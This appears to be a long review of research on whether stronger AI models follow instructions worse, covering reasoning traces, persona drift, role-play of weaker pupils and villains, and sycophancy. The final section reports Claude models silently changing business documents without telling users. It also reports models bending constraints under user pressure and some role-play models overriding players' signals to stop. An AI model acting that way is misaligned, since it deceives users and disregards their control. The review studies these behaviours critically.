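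This test treats the models as if they had answered different prompts. A paired test would be better and might give a stronger result. It counts the prompts on which only one of the two models complied, so it requires each model's result on each prompt.

The IFEval scores suggest any real difference is small. With reasoning on, Qwen3-14B led by 2 points, or 11 prompts out of 541, and with reasoning off the two models scored nearly the same. Qwen3-4B also beat Qwen3-8B by 6.2 points on MathIF, but scored lower on IFEval with reasoning on or off.

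Larger models did better in every other family on MathIF. The Qwen-based DeepSeek models scored 17%, 26%, 39% and 43%, in order of size from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Fu and colleagues stress that Qwen3-4B beat a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters, but the two models come from different developers, and the 2.6-point gap could easily be due to chance.

### Training on mathematics alone

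Fu and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning training directly by training four small Qwen2.5 models in several ways. One method trained the models to imitate about 18,000 correct worked solutions by QwQ-32B, a stronger reasoning model. Another used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. Compliance changed most in Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Hard accuracy | Soft accuracy | Average mathematics score |
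|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.95% | 33.13% | 13.59% |
| Worked solutions | 7.86% | 21.03% | 23.10% |
| Worked solutions, then reinforcement learning | 7.62% | 21.07% | 32.82% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 10.48% | 27.26% | 28.39% |
| Reinforcement learning with a format reward | 14.52% | 32.50% | 24.80% |

Training on worked solutions cut hard accuracy from 67 prompts to 33, a drop much too large to be sampling error (z ≈ 3.6). Reinforcement learning alone reduced compliance less and improved mathematical performance more.

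The format reward gave the model a small bonus for enclosing its reasoning in special markers. It did not reward following the user's constraints, yet hard accuracy ended up close to its starting level. Fu and colleagues suggest that separating reasoning from the answer helps a model comply with constraints. The scoring could also explain the gain if the scoring program checked unmarked reasoning along with the answer, as Vasileva's did.

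The other three models started with a hard accuracy of between 9% and 10%, so they had little compliance to lose. No method lowered their accuracy by more than 2.2 points, which is within sampling error. After training on worked solutions, all four models scored about 8%. That may be close to the floor for MathIF, since some constraints are easy to meet by accident.

Qwen2.5-7B followed instructions poorly before the training. Its name lacks the "Instruct" that Qwen gives its assistant models, so it was probably a text predictor with little or no instruction tuning. The experiment therefore shows that training on mathematics alone can remove the little compliance such a model has, but not that it would do the same to a good assistant.

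Fu and colleagues report that reasoning models scored lower on IFEval than Instruct models built from the same base, but the two kinds of model had different post-training throughout. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) cites the MathIF results when it warns that reasoning training can make models less controllable. It recommends that developers reward models for following instructions or format, or at least test instruction-following separately.

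### Longer traces and a repeated constraint

Fu and colleagues propose that long reasoning hurts compliance by putting more text between the constraint and the answer. When they sorted three models' responses by the length of the reasoning trace, compliance fell as the traces got longer. This is weak evidence because problem difficulty could explain both the longer traces and the lower compliance. Hard problems need longer traces, and the 23 models also complied best on the easiest set of problems.

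A second experiment kept the problems the same. Whenever a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model tried to end its trace, the researchers inserted "Wait" to make it continue. Soft accuracy fell steadily as they increased the number of insertions from two to eight. Problem difficulty can't explain the drop, but being made to continue after reaching an answer is different from needing a long trace to find one.

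The researchers also trained the same model with reinforcement learning, giving no reward to any response that exceeded a length limit.

| Length limit in training | Hard accuracy | Soft accuracy | Average mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 17.14% | 36.62% | 36.13% |
| 1,000 tokens | 19.05% | 39.88% | 28.73% |
| 2,000 tokens | 16.43% | 36.75% | 36.32% |
| 4,000 tokens | 16.91% | 35.87% | 40.03% |
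| 8,000 tokens | 14.29% | 34.13% | 39.82% |

Soft accuracy fell with every increase in the limit. Hard accuracy fell less consistently, and the difference between the shortest and longest limits was only 20 prompts (z ≈ 1.9). The last doubling of the limit lowered compliance without improving mathematics performance.

Repeating the constraint at the end of the trace had a much larger effect. Qwen3-32B met all the constraints in 59.29% of prompts, up from 43.81% (65 more prompts), but solved 63.81% of the problems, down from 70.00% (26 fewer). The reminder made the trace longer, so length alone can't be what prevents compliance. The model could evidently follow many constraints that it normally broke.

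The remedy worked less well on weaker models. The 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model gained 4.5 points of hard accuracy, but the share of problems it solved fell by 9.3 points. Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B gained less than one point of soft accuracy, and the share of problems it solved fell from 51.90% to 30.00%.

### Asking a model to think first

In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning on more ordinary requests. They used IFEval and ComplexBench, a set of 1,150 instructions whose conditions can depend on one another. Each model answered once directly and once after a prompt told it to think step by step about the constraints. The researchers scored only the final answer.

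Thinking before answering lowered the scores of 13 of 14 models on IFEval and all 14 on ComplexBench. The loss on IFEval was 16.2 points for Llama 3 8B and 0.4 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The prompt may have caused part of the loss, because it also told the models to label their thinking and their answer, which gave them more instructions to follow.

Li and colleagues read the responses to see what had changed. Reasoning sometimes worked as a checklist. For example, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to repeat a request before answering it, it left out the repetition in its direct answer but included it after reasoning. Reasoning also helped models meet unusual requirements, such as using the letter "q" six times.

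In other cases, the models planned the content carefully but neglected a simple rule, such as a word limit. They also added explanations or translations that seemed helpful but broke a constraint, such as English text in a response that had to be entirely in another language.

The researchers then tried four remedies: showing the model corrected examples, having it review and revise its answer, letting it decide whether to reason, and training a separate classifier to make that decision. The table gives IFEval scores for six of the models, with the two remedies that worked best on that benchmark.

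| Model | Direct answer | Thinking first | Thinking, then review | Classifier decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 49.0% | 40.7% | 34.9% | 47.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.2% | 59.0% | 65.1% | 69.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.6% | 77.3% | 84.3% | 83.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6% | 57.7% | 74.3% | 68.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 85.2% | 84.3% | 88.3% | 84.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6% | 90.2% | 92.1% | 90.4% |

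Li and colleagues recommend the classifier as the most consistent method. But on IFEval it scored below the direct answer for 10 of the 13 models in their full table, so for most models it would have been simpler and slightly better never to reason. (The comparison is approximate because they tested the classifier on only half of the prompts.)

Seven of the 13 models scored higher when they checked their draft against each constraint than when they answered directly. The largest gain was 10.7 points, for Qwen2.5 7B. Reasoning can therefore improve compliance when it is about the constraints. But the weakest models often made their answers worse when they reviewed them, and on ComplexBench the review lowered most models' scores. The corrected examples also lowered several models' scores, taking Llama 3 8B from 59.0% to 36.8%.

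### How a distant constraint loses influence

A language model produces each token using attention, which gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. A long reasoning trace could do harm by diluting the weight on a constraint. If all the weights were equal, a 20-token constraint would have 10% of the total after 200 tokens but only 0.5% after 4,000. Real models weight tokens unequally, though, and can learn to give more weight to the ones that matter.

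Li and colleagues measured models' attention to the words that stated the constraint as the models wrote their final answers. This attention was usually lower after reasoning than in a direct answer. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, it fell more on average when reasoning worsened compliance than when reasoning improved it. This fits the dilution account, but the researchers didn't test whether changing the attention would change compliance.

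Attention weights can also be misleading. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, points out that trained models often put a lot of weight on the first token of a text, even though it carries little information. Xiang instead gave small models pairs of different prompts, followed each pair with the same human-written text, and measured how far the models' internal states still differed. The difference shrank with the distance t from the prompt, approximately as

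difference ∝ t^−α, with α between about 0.55 and 0.7 in trained models.

With α = 0.6, the difference at 1,000 tokens is about a quarter of the difference at 100. When Xiang artificially increased attention to an instruction, the models followed it better, which is more direct evidence that attention matters. The models also began to repeat the instruction in their output.

Unlike the text in this experiment, a reasoning trace usually discusses the request, so it can restate the constraint shortly before the answer. But Senthil Kumar found that in about half of cases, the passage most relevant to the constraint fell in the first third of the trace, so models often consider a constraint early and then write much more. This may be why Fu and colleagues' reminder at the end helped so much.

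Li and colleagues found almost no correlation between the length of the reasoning and its effect on compliance (−0.18 to 0.15 across models and benchmarks). Senthil Kumar also found only weak correlations, some positive and some negative. If dilution were the main problem, longer traces should go with worse compliance. The traces differ in other ways, so length could still have an effect, but these results make a large one less likely.

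Extra tasks can put distance between a constraint and the end of a response, even without a long reasoning trace. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Mittal (2026) added tasks after IFEval prompts. With five arithmetic problems added, compliance fell from 86.1% to 66.7% for o4-mini, from 89.3% to 72.2% for DeepSeek V3.1 and from 88.9% to 70.4% for Llama 3.3 70B. Compliance fell only slightly more for o4-mini, the reasoning model, than for the other two.

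When Mittal added a single arithmetic problem, compliance fell most for constraints on the end of the response and barely changed for bans on commas or particular words. Mittal suggests that a model can apply a ban at every token but has to remember a closing phrase until the end. A simpler possibility is that a model told to end an essay with a phrase and then solve a problem might put the phrase after the essay, which the program would mark as a failure because the phrase wasn't last. Mittal also tested each type of constraint with only six prompts.

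Stating the constraint prominently and adding a reminder raised compliance to between 90% and 100%, often higher than without any added task. But these prompts also left out the original IFEval task, such as writing an essay, so the models had less to do. The reminder therefore probably explains only part of the improvement.

### Switching reasoning on and off

The cleanest way to isolate the effect of reasoning is to switch it on and off in the same model. The parameters and the user's prompt stay the same, so differences in training can't affect the comparison. In Senthil Kumar's IFEval results, reasoning lowered the scores of all five Qwen3 models by 0.55 to 3.52 points. It raised the scores of three of Tencent's Hunyuan models by 1.48 to 3.33 points and left a fourth unchanged.

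Each net change combines many individual changes in both directions. For Qwen3-1.7B, which had the largest drop, reasoning turned about 64 passes into failures and 45 failures into passes. A paired test of this difference gives z ≈ 1.8, so even this drop could be due to chance. All five Qwen3 models declined, which is better evidence of a small real effect in that family.

Reasoning helped with some constraints and hurt with others. Senthil Kumar used the Qwen3 results to sort types of constraint into two groups. Five types mostly improved with reasoning. They involve counting or planning across the whole response, such as a word count or a number of highlighted sections. The nine types that got worse depend on exact form, such as all capitals, no commas or a set closing phrase.

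Senthil Kumar grouped the constraints after seeing the Qwen3 results, which guaranteed a difference between the groups for Qwen3. The Hunyuan models provide a real test because Senthil Kumar fixed the groups before seeing their results. Reasoning improved all four Hunyuan models on the counting and planning constraints, by 10.6 to 20.1 points, and made all four worse on exact form, by 5.3 to 9.6 points.

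Much of the loss on exact form comes from longer answers, which leave more room for slips. Across the Qwen3 models, reasoning lowered scores on these constraints by 8.5 points. When Senthil Kumar compared only pairs of answers of similar length, the loss was about 2 points. This comparison leaves out the cases where reasoning changed the answer most, so the remaining loss is uncertain.

Senthil Kumar also tested whether the failures begin before the model writes its trace. For cases that passed in one mode and failed in the other, the experiment took part of the model's internal activity during prompt reading in the passing run and copied it into the failing run. At least one of these swaps corrected the answer in 52% of the exact-form failures and 31% of the counting and planning failures. Many exact-form failures might therefore start before the trace, in which case dilution could not be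 their main cause. But a swap from the mode without reasoning could also correct an answer by making the model reason less.

Reasoning can help considerably on more complex instructions. *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* (2025) compared DeepSeek R1's normal responses with those it gave when an empty reasoning trace made it skip reasoning. Reasoning raised the average score over seven instruction benchmarks from 80.83 to 86.19. The IFEval score did not change, while the ComplexBench score rose from 78.63 to 86.24. R1 does not normally answer without reasoning, which may account for some of the gain.

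*Position, Role or Label?* (2026) also tested models with reasoning on and off, giving conflicting instructions to 12 sizes of Qwen models. Nine of them followed a stated rule about which instruction took priority more often with reasoning on, although the two modes also used different sampling settings. Reasoning had no consistent effect on whether the models obeyed the system message, which contains the developer's standing instructions.

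The other comparison concerned a style of behaviour called "warm restraint". *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reports that turning reasoning on made three of 11 models significantly better at it and none significantly worse. Large drops appeared only when a model trained for reasoning was compared with a separate model trained for chat. Those drops came from other differences in the models' training, so it would have been wrong to attribute them to reasoning.

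### Newer reasoning models at work

*The Instruction Gap* (Tripathi, Allu and Ahmed, 2026) used 600 queries from companies to test whether newer reasoning models are poor at following business instructions, as they should be if reasoning training inevitably reduced compliance. The models had to answer from supplied documents in roles such as IT support agent, while following rules on scope, format, tone and procedure. Claude Sonnet 4 counted the violations.

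| Model | Violations |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 660 |
| GPT-5-mini | 700 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, without reasoning | 731 |
| GPT-4.1 | 782 |
| o4-mini | 812 |
| GPT-5-nano | 848 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1,061 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 1,094 |
| GPT-4o | 1,121 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning | 1,202 |

GPT-5, a reasoning model, broke the fewest instructions of the 13 configurations tested. It had about 19% fewer violations than o4-mini and 38% fewer than DeepSeek R1, both older reasoning models. Within the GPT-5 family, the larger models complied better.

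In tests by Tripathi and colleagues, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 answered without reasoning and had fewer violations than the reasoning models o4-mini and R1. This contradicts the paper's claim that models with reasoning consistently outperformed those without it, though the Claude result should be treated with some caution because the model was judging its own responses. The best evidence on reasoning itself comes from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had 9% fewer violations with reasoning on.

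Reasoning models also do well on IFBench, which tests 58 checkable constraints chosen to differ from those that models usually train on. On Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, Grok 4.3 leads with 83.3%, and Grok 4.20 in its reasoning mode is joint second with 82.9%. These scores show that a model can be good at both reasoning and following constraints, but not that reasoning caused the good results.

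### Constraints on the trace itself

A user may also want to control a model's reasoning, for example to read it in French or keep it short. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested six open reasoning models on 300 questions, each with one constraint on the reasoning trace. The constraints covered language, length, a closing disclaimer, JSON format, capital letters and commas. A separate run applied the same constraints to reasoning written in the main response.

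The models complied in 15.6% of reasoning traces on average, compared with 57.3% of main responses. The best, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, complied in 25.0% of traces and 78.7% of responses. No model produced a trace in JSON or entirely in capitals.

Even 15.6% overstates how well the models controlled their traces. English was the required language in 14 of the 52 language prompts, so a model that always reasons in English would pass 27% of them. Kwon and colleagues also set the length limit so that about a fifth of ordinary traces would meet it. A model that ignored every constraint could therefore score up to about 8% overall. DeepSeek R1 clearly followed the language constraint, since it passed every language prompt.

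Compliance in the trace was also lower on harder sets of questions, even after the researchers accounted for reasoning length. The correlation between compliance and accuracy averaged 0.78, but each model's correlation was calculated from only five datasets. Telling a model that its trace had broken the rule and letting it answer again raised compliance by an average of 16.6 points. Much of this gain came from the length limit, because the second traces were often shorter anyway.

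Kwon and colleagues tested only finished models, so we can't tell from their results whether reasoning training caused the problem. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reports that larger models comply better with constraints inside the reasoning trace, but that compliance falls with more reasoning training and longer thinking.

Training a model on reasoning traces that obey the constraints can improve its compliance. Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on 238 such examples, which raised its compliance in the trace from 11% to 27% and lowered its accuracy on the questions from 77% to 73%. With 715 more examples, compliance reached 44%, but accuracy dropped to 68%. The researchers attribute the loss of accuracy to overfitting, because the training examples came from different kinds of questions than the test did. If they are right,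 more varied examples might avoid much of that loss.

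## Keeping a persona and playing a weaker character

Playing a character requires three separate abilities from a model. It has to adopt the persona, for example by answering in the voice of a pirate. It has to keep the persona up, perhaps over hundreds of turns. And if the character is a struggling pupil or a liar, it has to hold back knowledge or good manners it would normally show. A model can be good at one of these and bad at another. For example, it can keep up a struggling pupil's voice throughout a conversation but still solve problems the pupil couldn't.

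Researchers have reported that stronger models are worse at keeping a persona and at playing less able characters, but neither finding holds as a general rule. There is stronger evidence that models have trouble playing unpleasant characters, though post-training explains this better than capability does.

### Do larger models drift more?

The claim that persona drift grows with model size comes from *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents* (Choi, Hong and colleagues, 2024). They had two copies of the same model discuss 36 personal questions from a psychology experiment on creating closeness between people, such as what they would most regret never having told someone. After the 12th, 24th and 36th questions, the model filled in questionnaires about personality, relationships, motivation and emotion, with the conversation so far in its prompt. The questionnaires measured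 40 factors, such as extraversion, and a factor counted as stable if its score did not change significantly between the three points.

The table gives the number of stable factors for each of the nine models. The last column leaves out a six-factor questionnaire on how the model rates its partner as a friend.

| Model | Stable factors (of 40) | Without the friendship questionnaire (of 34) |
|---|---|---|
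| Llama 3.1 8B | 23 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7 | 7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 27 | 21 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 19 | 19 |
| Qwen2 7B | 20 | 15 |
| Qwen2 72B | 16 | 16 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 |

The smallest model in each open family had the most stable factors. But one questionnaire asked about friendship, and those answers should change during a conversation designed to create friendship. Without that questionnaire, the effect of size nearly disappears for Mixtral and disappears completely for Qwen2. It remains large for Llama, where the whole drop in stability occurs between 8 and 70 billion parameters.

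A more basic problem is that Choi and colleagues assigned no persona in this comparison, so it measures the models' stability, not their compliance. The researchers did tell the models to share their thoughts with a partner, but the small ones often replied that they were an AI and had no personal experiences. Larger models invented personal histories, including a doctorate and a childhood holiday at the beach. The small models were therefore steadier partly because they declined to join in, which is arguably worse compliance.

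Choi and colleagues suggest that larger models drift because the life stories they invent feed into their later answers. This is plausible, but a detailed life story could also make a model more consistent by giving it something to stick to. The researchers did not test either possibility directly.

If the drift came from models making up details, giving them a persona should reduce it. Choi and colleagues tested this only with GPT-4o and Llama 405B, which they describe as the two models that drifted most, although Llama 70B had one stable factor fewer than 405B. With outgoing, goal-focused personas, Llama 405B's stable factors rose from 7 to 16, but GPT-4o's fell from 5 to 2. With emotionally sensitive, easily influenced personas, Llama 405B had 10 and GPT-4o had 6.

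These results are hard to interpret. The persona tests used 10 conversations per condition instead of 20, which makes real changes harder to detect and so makes a model look more stable. An easily influenced character should also change during an intimate conversation, so some of the drift may come from the model playing its character well. No small model received a persona, so the study can't show whether size affects how well a model keeps one.

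### Drift in long coding sessions

*CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured drift in much longer sessions, in which models used tools to work on software. It too studied the models' default persona rather than an assigned one. When asked in a new chat for their favourite programming language, many models explain that they don't have preferences, but after hours of coding the same models may simply choose Python.

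The researchers copied a real session at 12 points, asked each copy five questions of this kind, and discarded the copy so the questions could not affect the rest of the session. A judge model scored the answers from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully in the assistant's usual manner). For comparison, the researchers asked the same questions after meaningless filler text of the same length. Drift is the score after filler minus the score after the real session.

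Of 23 models from ten organisations, 17 drifted by at least 0.30 points. Neither a model's developer nor its being a reasoning model predicted how much it drifted. Size and tier also had no consistent effect within model families in these results.

| Developer | Drift, from the smallest or lowest-tier model to the largest or highest |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Haiku 4.5: 0.83; Sonnet 4.5: 0.63; Opus 4.1: −0.05 |
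| OpenAI | GPT-5-mini: 0.65; GPT-5: 0.28 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 0.43; Gemini 2.5 Pro: 0.38 |
| Mistral | Small: 0.27; Medium: 0.47; Large: 0.50 |
| Cohere | Command R7B: −0.15; Command A: 0.47 |
| NVIDIA | Nemotron Nano 30B: 0.33; Super 49B: 0.25; Super 120B: 0.83 |

The weakest model drifted most in the first three families, though only barely in Google's, and the strongest drifted most in the other three. Ding and colleagues consider the stability of Opus 4.1 the most pressing open question in their results. A floor effect might explain it. Opus 4.1 scored only 0.88 even after filler, while Haiku started at 2.23, so Opus 4.1 was already expressing preferences and had little of the usual manner to lose.

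All 23 models were also continuing a session that Claude had written, so for most of them the test measures how readily they pick up another model's manner. They might drift differently in a session they had written themselves.

A larger test with 57 sessions confirmed that models differ in how much they drift, but the average depended on the judge model. It was 0.17 with one judge and −0.12 with another. Haiku (0.62) and GPT-5.5 (0.49) drifted more than Sonnet 5 (0.16) and Opus 4.8 (0.04), whichever judge scored them. Stronger Claude models were not always steadier. When newer models were added in September 2026, Opus 5 drifted more than any other model (1.20), while GPT-6 hardly drifted at all (0.01).

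Naming a favourite language doesn't break any instruction, so Ding and colleagues tested compliance separately by asking for a single command with no introduction or formatting. The four Claude models in the first test complied less often after real sessions than after filler. The difference was largest for Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, at 53 percentage points, followed by 38 for Sonnet 4.5, 20 for Sonnet 4.6 and 18 for Opus 4.1. Opus 4.1 complied less often even though its persona did not drift, so the two problems can occur separately.

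### What restored the persona

Ding and colleagues could restore the default persona with an exchange of about 78 tokens. They reminded the model that it was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, then demonstrated a one-line answer. The table shows the results for Claude Sonnet 5 on the same scale from 0 to 3.

| Text added to the session | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.54 |
| An unrelated exchange of the same shape (three versions) | 1.90 to 2.16 |
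| The reminder and demonstration | 2.91 |
| The instructions alone, before the session and again before the question | 2.99 |

The unrelated exchanges recovered part of the score, so some of the effect comes from any tidy interruption. Most of it comes from the reminder's content, which is unsurprising because the reminder states almost exactly what the judge will reward. The result does show that a model can still follow an instruction about its persona after a very long session.

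Other remedies worked less well. Coding tools regularly replace a long history with a summary to save space, but the average drift barely changed across 169 of these summaries. The effect of restating the user's original goal faded. A reminder in the system message was also less effective than one in a recent turn. Sonnet 4.5, for example, scored 2.57 with the reminder in the system message and 3.00 with it in a recent turn. Fu and colleagues' reminders at the end of a reasoning trace likewise worked by placing the instruction close to the answer.

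The reminder improved compliance with format constraints about as much as an unrelated exchange did. In a test of four strict formats, Sonnet 5's compliance rose from 82.1% to 90.2% with the reminder and to 89.4% with the unrelated exchange.

### Playing a pupil who knows less

Suppose a pupil always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger one, and so calculates 52 − 27 as 35. To play this pupil, a model has to avoid the correct answer, 25, and work out which wrong answer the pupil would give. A strong model should be better at working out the pupil's answer, but it may find it harder to avoid the correct one, because its prior and its post-training both favour the correct answer. A weak model may avoid 25 just by being bad at arithmetic, but an answer such as 24 would not reproduce the pupil's mistake.

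A test that looks only at overall accuracy can't tell these apart. Suppose real pupils get 69% of questions right. A weak model that scores 70% as itself and 69% in character looks almost perfect, although the instruction has barely changed its behaviour. A strong model that drops from 98% to 85% looks worse but has responded much more to the instruction. (These model scores are invented.)

This problem affects the best-known evidence that stronger models simulate pupils less realistically. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026) compared models with 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6 on reading questions. The prompt told the model to answer as a typical pupil aged 10 or 11, who might not always be right. The study then measured how far the distribution of the models' scores diverged from that of the real pupils, with zero meaning that the two were identical.

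| Who answered | Correct answers | Divergence from real pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Real pupils | 68.7% | – |
| A second group of real pupils | 66.1% | 0.006 |
| Random guessing | 37.8% | 0.518 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.8% | 0.646 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.4% | 0.732 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 97.2% | 0.713 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 98.5% | 0.773 |

The stronger model was less realistic in both pairs. However, the models in each pair differed in accuracy by less than two percentage points, while every model was at least 27 points too accurate. The weaker models may have come slightly closer to the pupils only because they made a few more mistakes of their own. Random guessing, which involves no acting, came closer still. Asking the same models to answer as themselves would show how much the persona changed their answers.

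The prompt may also have been a poor way to ask for realistic errors. If most pupils get a question right, the typical pupil's answer is the right one. A model that always gave the most common answer among pupils would arguably be following the prompt, but it would probably score well above 69%.

More specific instructions seem to favour stronger models. In *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026) studied simulated pupils that teachers use for practice. Each pupil had a profile of what they knew, how they reasoned and which misconceptions they had to keep. The researchers collected moments when the simulator had shown too much knowledge and replayed them with GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.3-chat and GPT-5.5, testing GPT-5.5 with reasoning off and with reasoning set to high. More capable models generally broke the profile less often.

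Conversation made the task harder. Given only the teacher's question, GPT-5.3-chat broke the profile in 61.7% of the subtraction cases and 21.6% of the science cases. When its system message included the conversation so far, the rates were 90.0% and 47.1%. A teacher's follow-up questions encourage the pupil to notice a mistake, and a helpful assistant would normally do so. High reasoning effort made GPT-5.5 slightly better on isolated questions but worse in conversation.

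The failure rates are high partly because Xu and colleagues chose cases in which one simulator, GPT-5.3-chat, had already failed. This selection biases the results against GPT-5.3-chat and probably makes the other models look better by comparison. It matters less when comparing those other models with each other, such as GPT-4o with GPT-5.5. The study is also small and exploratory, and human reviewers agreed with the judge models' majority verdict on only 81% of the responses they checked.

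The two studies need not conflict. A detailed profile gives a strong model a specific wrong method to apply, whereas "a typical pupil" doesn't specify how often or where the model should fail. This explanation is a guess, because nobody has yet tested vague and detailed instructions on the same models and questions.

Other researchers no longer rely on the model to act less capable than it is. *HACHIMI-II* (2026) describes how a model playing a weak student either solves the problem anyway or makes an error where the real student would not. It has the model predict the student's next step as an observer, so the model does not have to pretend ignorance. Balog and Bakken limit how many facts the model can take from a text and make it answer from those facts alone. This brought the simulated scores closer to the real ones.

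### Playing a villain

Unpleasant characters pose a similar problem, but the model has to suppress its kindness or honesty instead of its knowledge. *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) had models play 800 fictional characters at four moral levels. Each portrayal lost points for every departure from character that a judge model found. The average score fell from 3.21 for moral paragons to 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains.

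Yi and colleagues also compared villain scores with ratings on Arena, a leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. They conclude that general ability poorly predicts how well a model plays villains. The correlation in their figures for 18 models is only about 0.04, which supports this conclusion. But it isn't evidence that stronger models are worse, because with so few models the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.5. Newer versions from the same developer scored considerably higher. GLM rose from 2.55 to 2.96 between versions 4.5 and 4.6, and DeepSeek rose from 2.41 to 2.71 between V3 and V3.1. Turning reasoning on made almost no difference.

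Yi and colleagues blame safety training, citing the low rank of the Claude models. But they did not measure how much safety training each model had, and Qwen3-Max, which is not known for caution, came last. The scores for individual traits don't fully fit the explanation either. Models lost more points on average when playing "loyal" villains (3.74) than "manipulative" (3.39) or "cruel" (3.33) ones, although only 23 villains were loyal.

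Models also sometimes fail by making characters too openly hostile rather than too nice. In one scene, two schemers were supposed to manipulate each other. Claude Opus 4.1 had them shout insults and threats, while GLM-4.6 wrote a tense battle of wits. Subtle deceit is harder to write than rage, so some of the lost points may come from a lack of skill rather than reluctance.

Comparing one model at two stages of post-training gives much better evidence about the cause. In *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026) scored a model after it had learned from example responses and again after training on preferences. The second stage cut its fidelity to immoral characters from 13.4 to 7.0, while fidelity to moral characters rose slightly, from 15.9 to 16.7. Size can't explain the change because it was the same at both stages. The overall quality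 of the model's scenes improved for both kinds of character, so a user who judged only the writing might not notice the loss.

Jun and colleagues also tested two sizes of Qwen3 in scenes with three characters. The 235-billion-parameter model scored 38.1 when at most one character was immoral and 29.7 when at least two were. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 24.9 and 18.9. The larger model lost more points, but the relative drops were similar, at 22% and 24%. Even in scenes with at least two immoral characters, the larger model scored higher than the smaller one did in scenes with at most one. The larger model is therefore the better choice for a convincing villain, even though it plays heroes better than villains.

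A high score for staying in character isn't always desirable. *RoleFUZZER* (Ghate, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) gave models the role of a game's antagonist and required them to remain menacing but respect any signal that the player wanted to stop. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to break character, while Qwen3-32B and Gemma 4 31B tended to override the player's signals. A test of persona alone would have favoured Qwen and Gemma, even though they tended to ignore the more important rule.

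## Pressure from the user, later instructions and the model's own judgement

A model may break a rule that it has been given and is able to follow. This can happen when the user pushes for something else, a document contains a new command, or the model judges the request unwise. If stronger models are more sensitive to what people want, or more inclined to act on their own judgement, any of these could make them follow the rule less than weaker models do.

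In recent tests, stronger models mostly followed standing rules at least as well as weaker ones. The most striking exception is two recent Claude models, which often changed business documents without telling the user. Anthropic's training choices explain this better than the models' capability does.

### Giving way to the user

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) reported that larger models were more sycophantic, meaning more likely to repeat a user's stated views back to them, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback did not remove the tendency. The sycophancy questions were matters of opinion, such as politics, and involved no standing rule. The result therefore shows that a user's beliefs influenced larger models more, but not that those models were worse at following instructions.

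Sycophancy can lower or raise compliance. If a developer has told a tutoring model never to give away answers and a pupil begs for one, a sycophantic model gives in and breaks the rule. But if a user wants a fifty-word answer to a question that needs two hundred, a model that defers to the user will write fifty words, while one that prioritises thoroughness may exceed the limit. Most compliance benchmarks resemble the second case, because the constraint is part of the user's latest request and nobody argues against it, so a sycophantic model may have an advantage on them.

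In the earlier model of opposing pulls, the user's apparent wishes would be a third pull, for or against the constraint. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, measured such a pull by adding a hint to multiple-choice questions that a professor, a friend or a dog thought a particular answer was right. In models from the Qwen, Gemma and SmolLM families, the hint raised the log-odds of the suggested answer by a roughly constant amount on average. Training with rewards could produce such a shift, because in the earlier formula a given difference in reward changes the log-odds by a fixed amount.

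The same shift in log-odds changes a model's answers much less often when the model knows the right answer. Suppose that without a hint, one model gives a wrong answer a probability of 20% and a better-informed model gives it 1%. A hint that adds 2 to the log-odds of that answer raises these probabilities to 65% and 7%. A count of changed answers would make the better-informed model look much less sycophantic, although the hint shifted both models' log-odds equally. Comparisons between small and large models can therefore mislead unless they account for what each model knew.

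The hints raised the log-odds even when the prompt described the source as inaccurate or warned the model not to trust it. The models that Guo and colleagues quote as deferring to the dog have only about 2 or 3 billion parameters, so small models can be sycophantic too.

### Breaking rules that the model can restate

Sycophancy is harder to identify when the user never asks the model to break a rule. *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) studied this situation with the DriftBench benchmark, in which seven models developed research proposals. Each of the 38 briefs had five to eight hard constraints, such as a limit on resources, and three to five forbidden moves. Over six turns, the user pressed for improvements with requests such as "Make it more novel" and "Add one more component". A system message told the model to keep track of the constraints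 and prefer a simple design.

After each of the first five turns, Kruthof made a copy of the conversation and, in that copy, asked the model to restate the brief's rules. The models could nearly always do so. After Kruthof corrected for answers cut short by a length limit, the last restatement was at least 80% accurate in every conversation with pressure. Yet many final proposals stretched or broke a constraint.

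The model could still read the brief in the conversation, so its restatements did not test memory. They show that it could find and repeat the rules when asked, but not that it considered them while writing.

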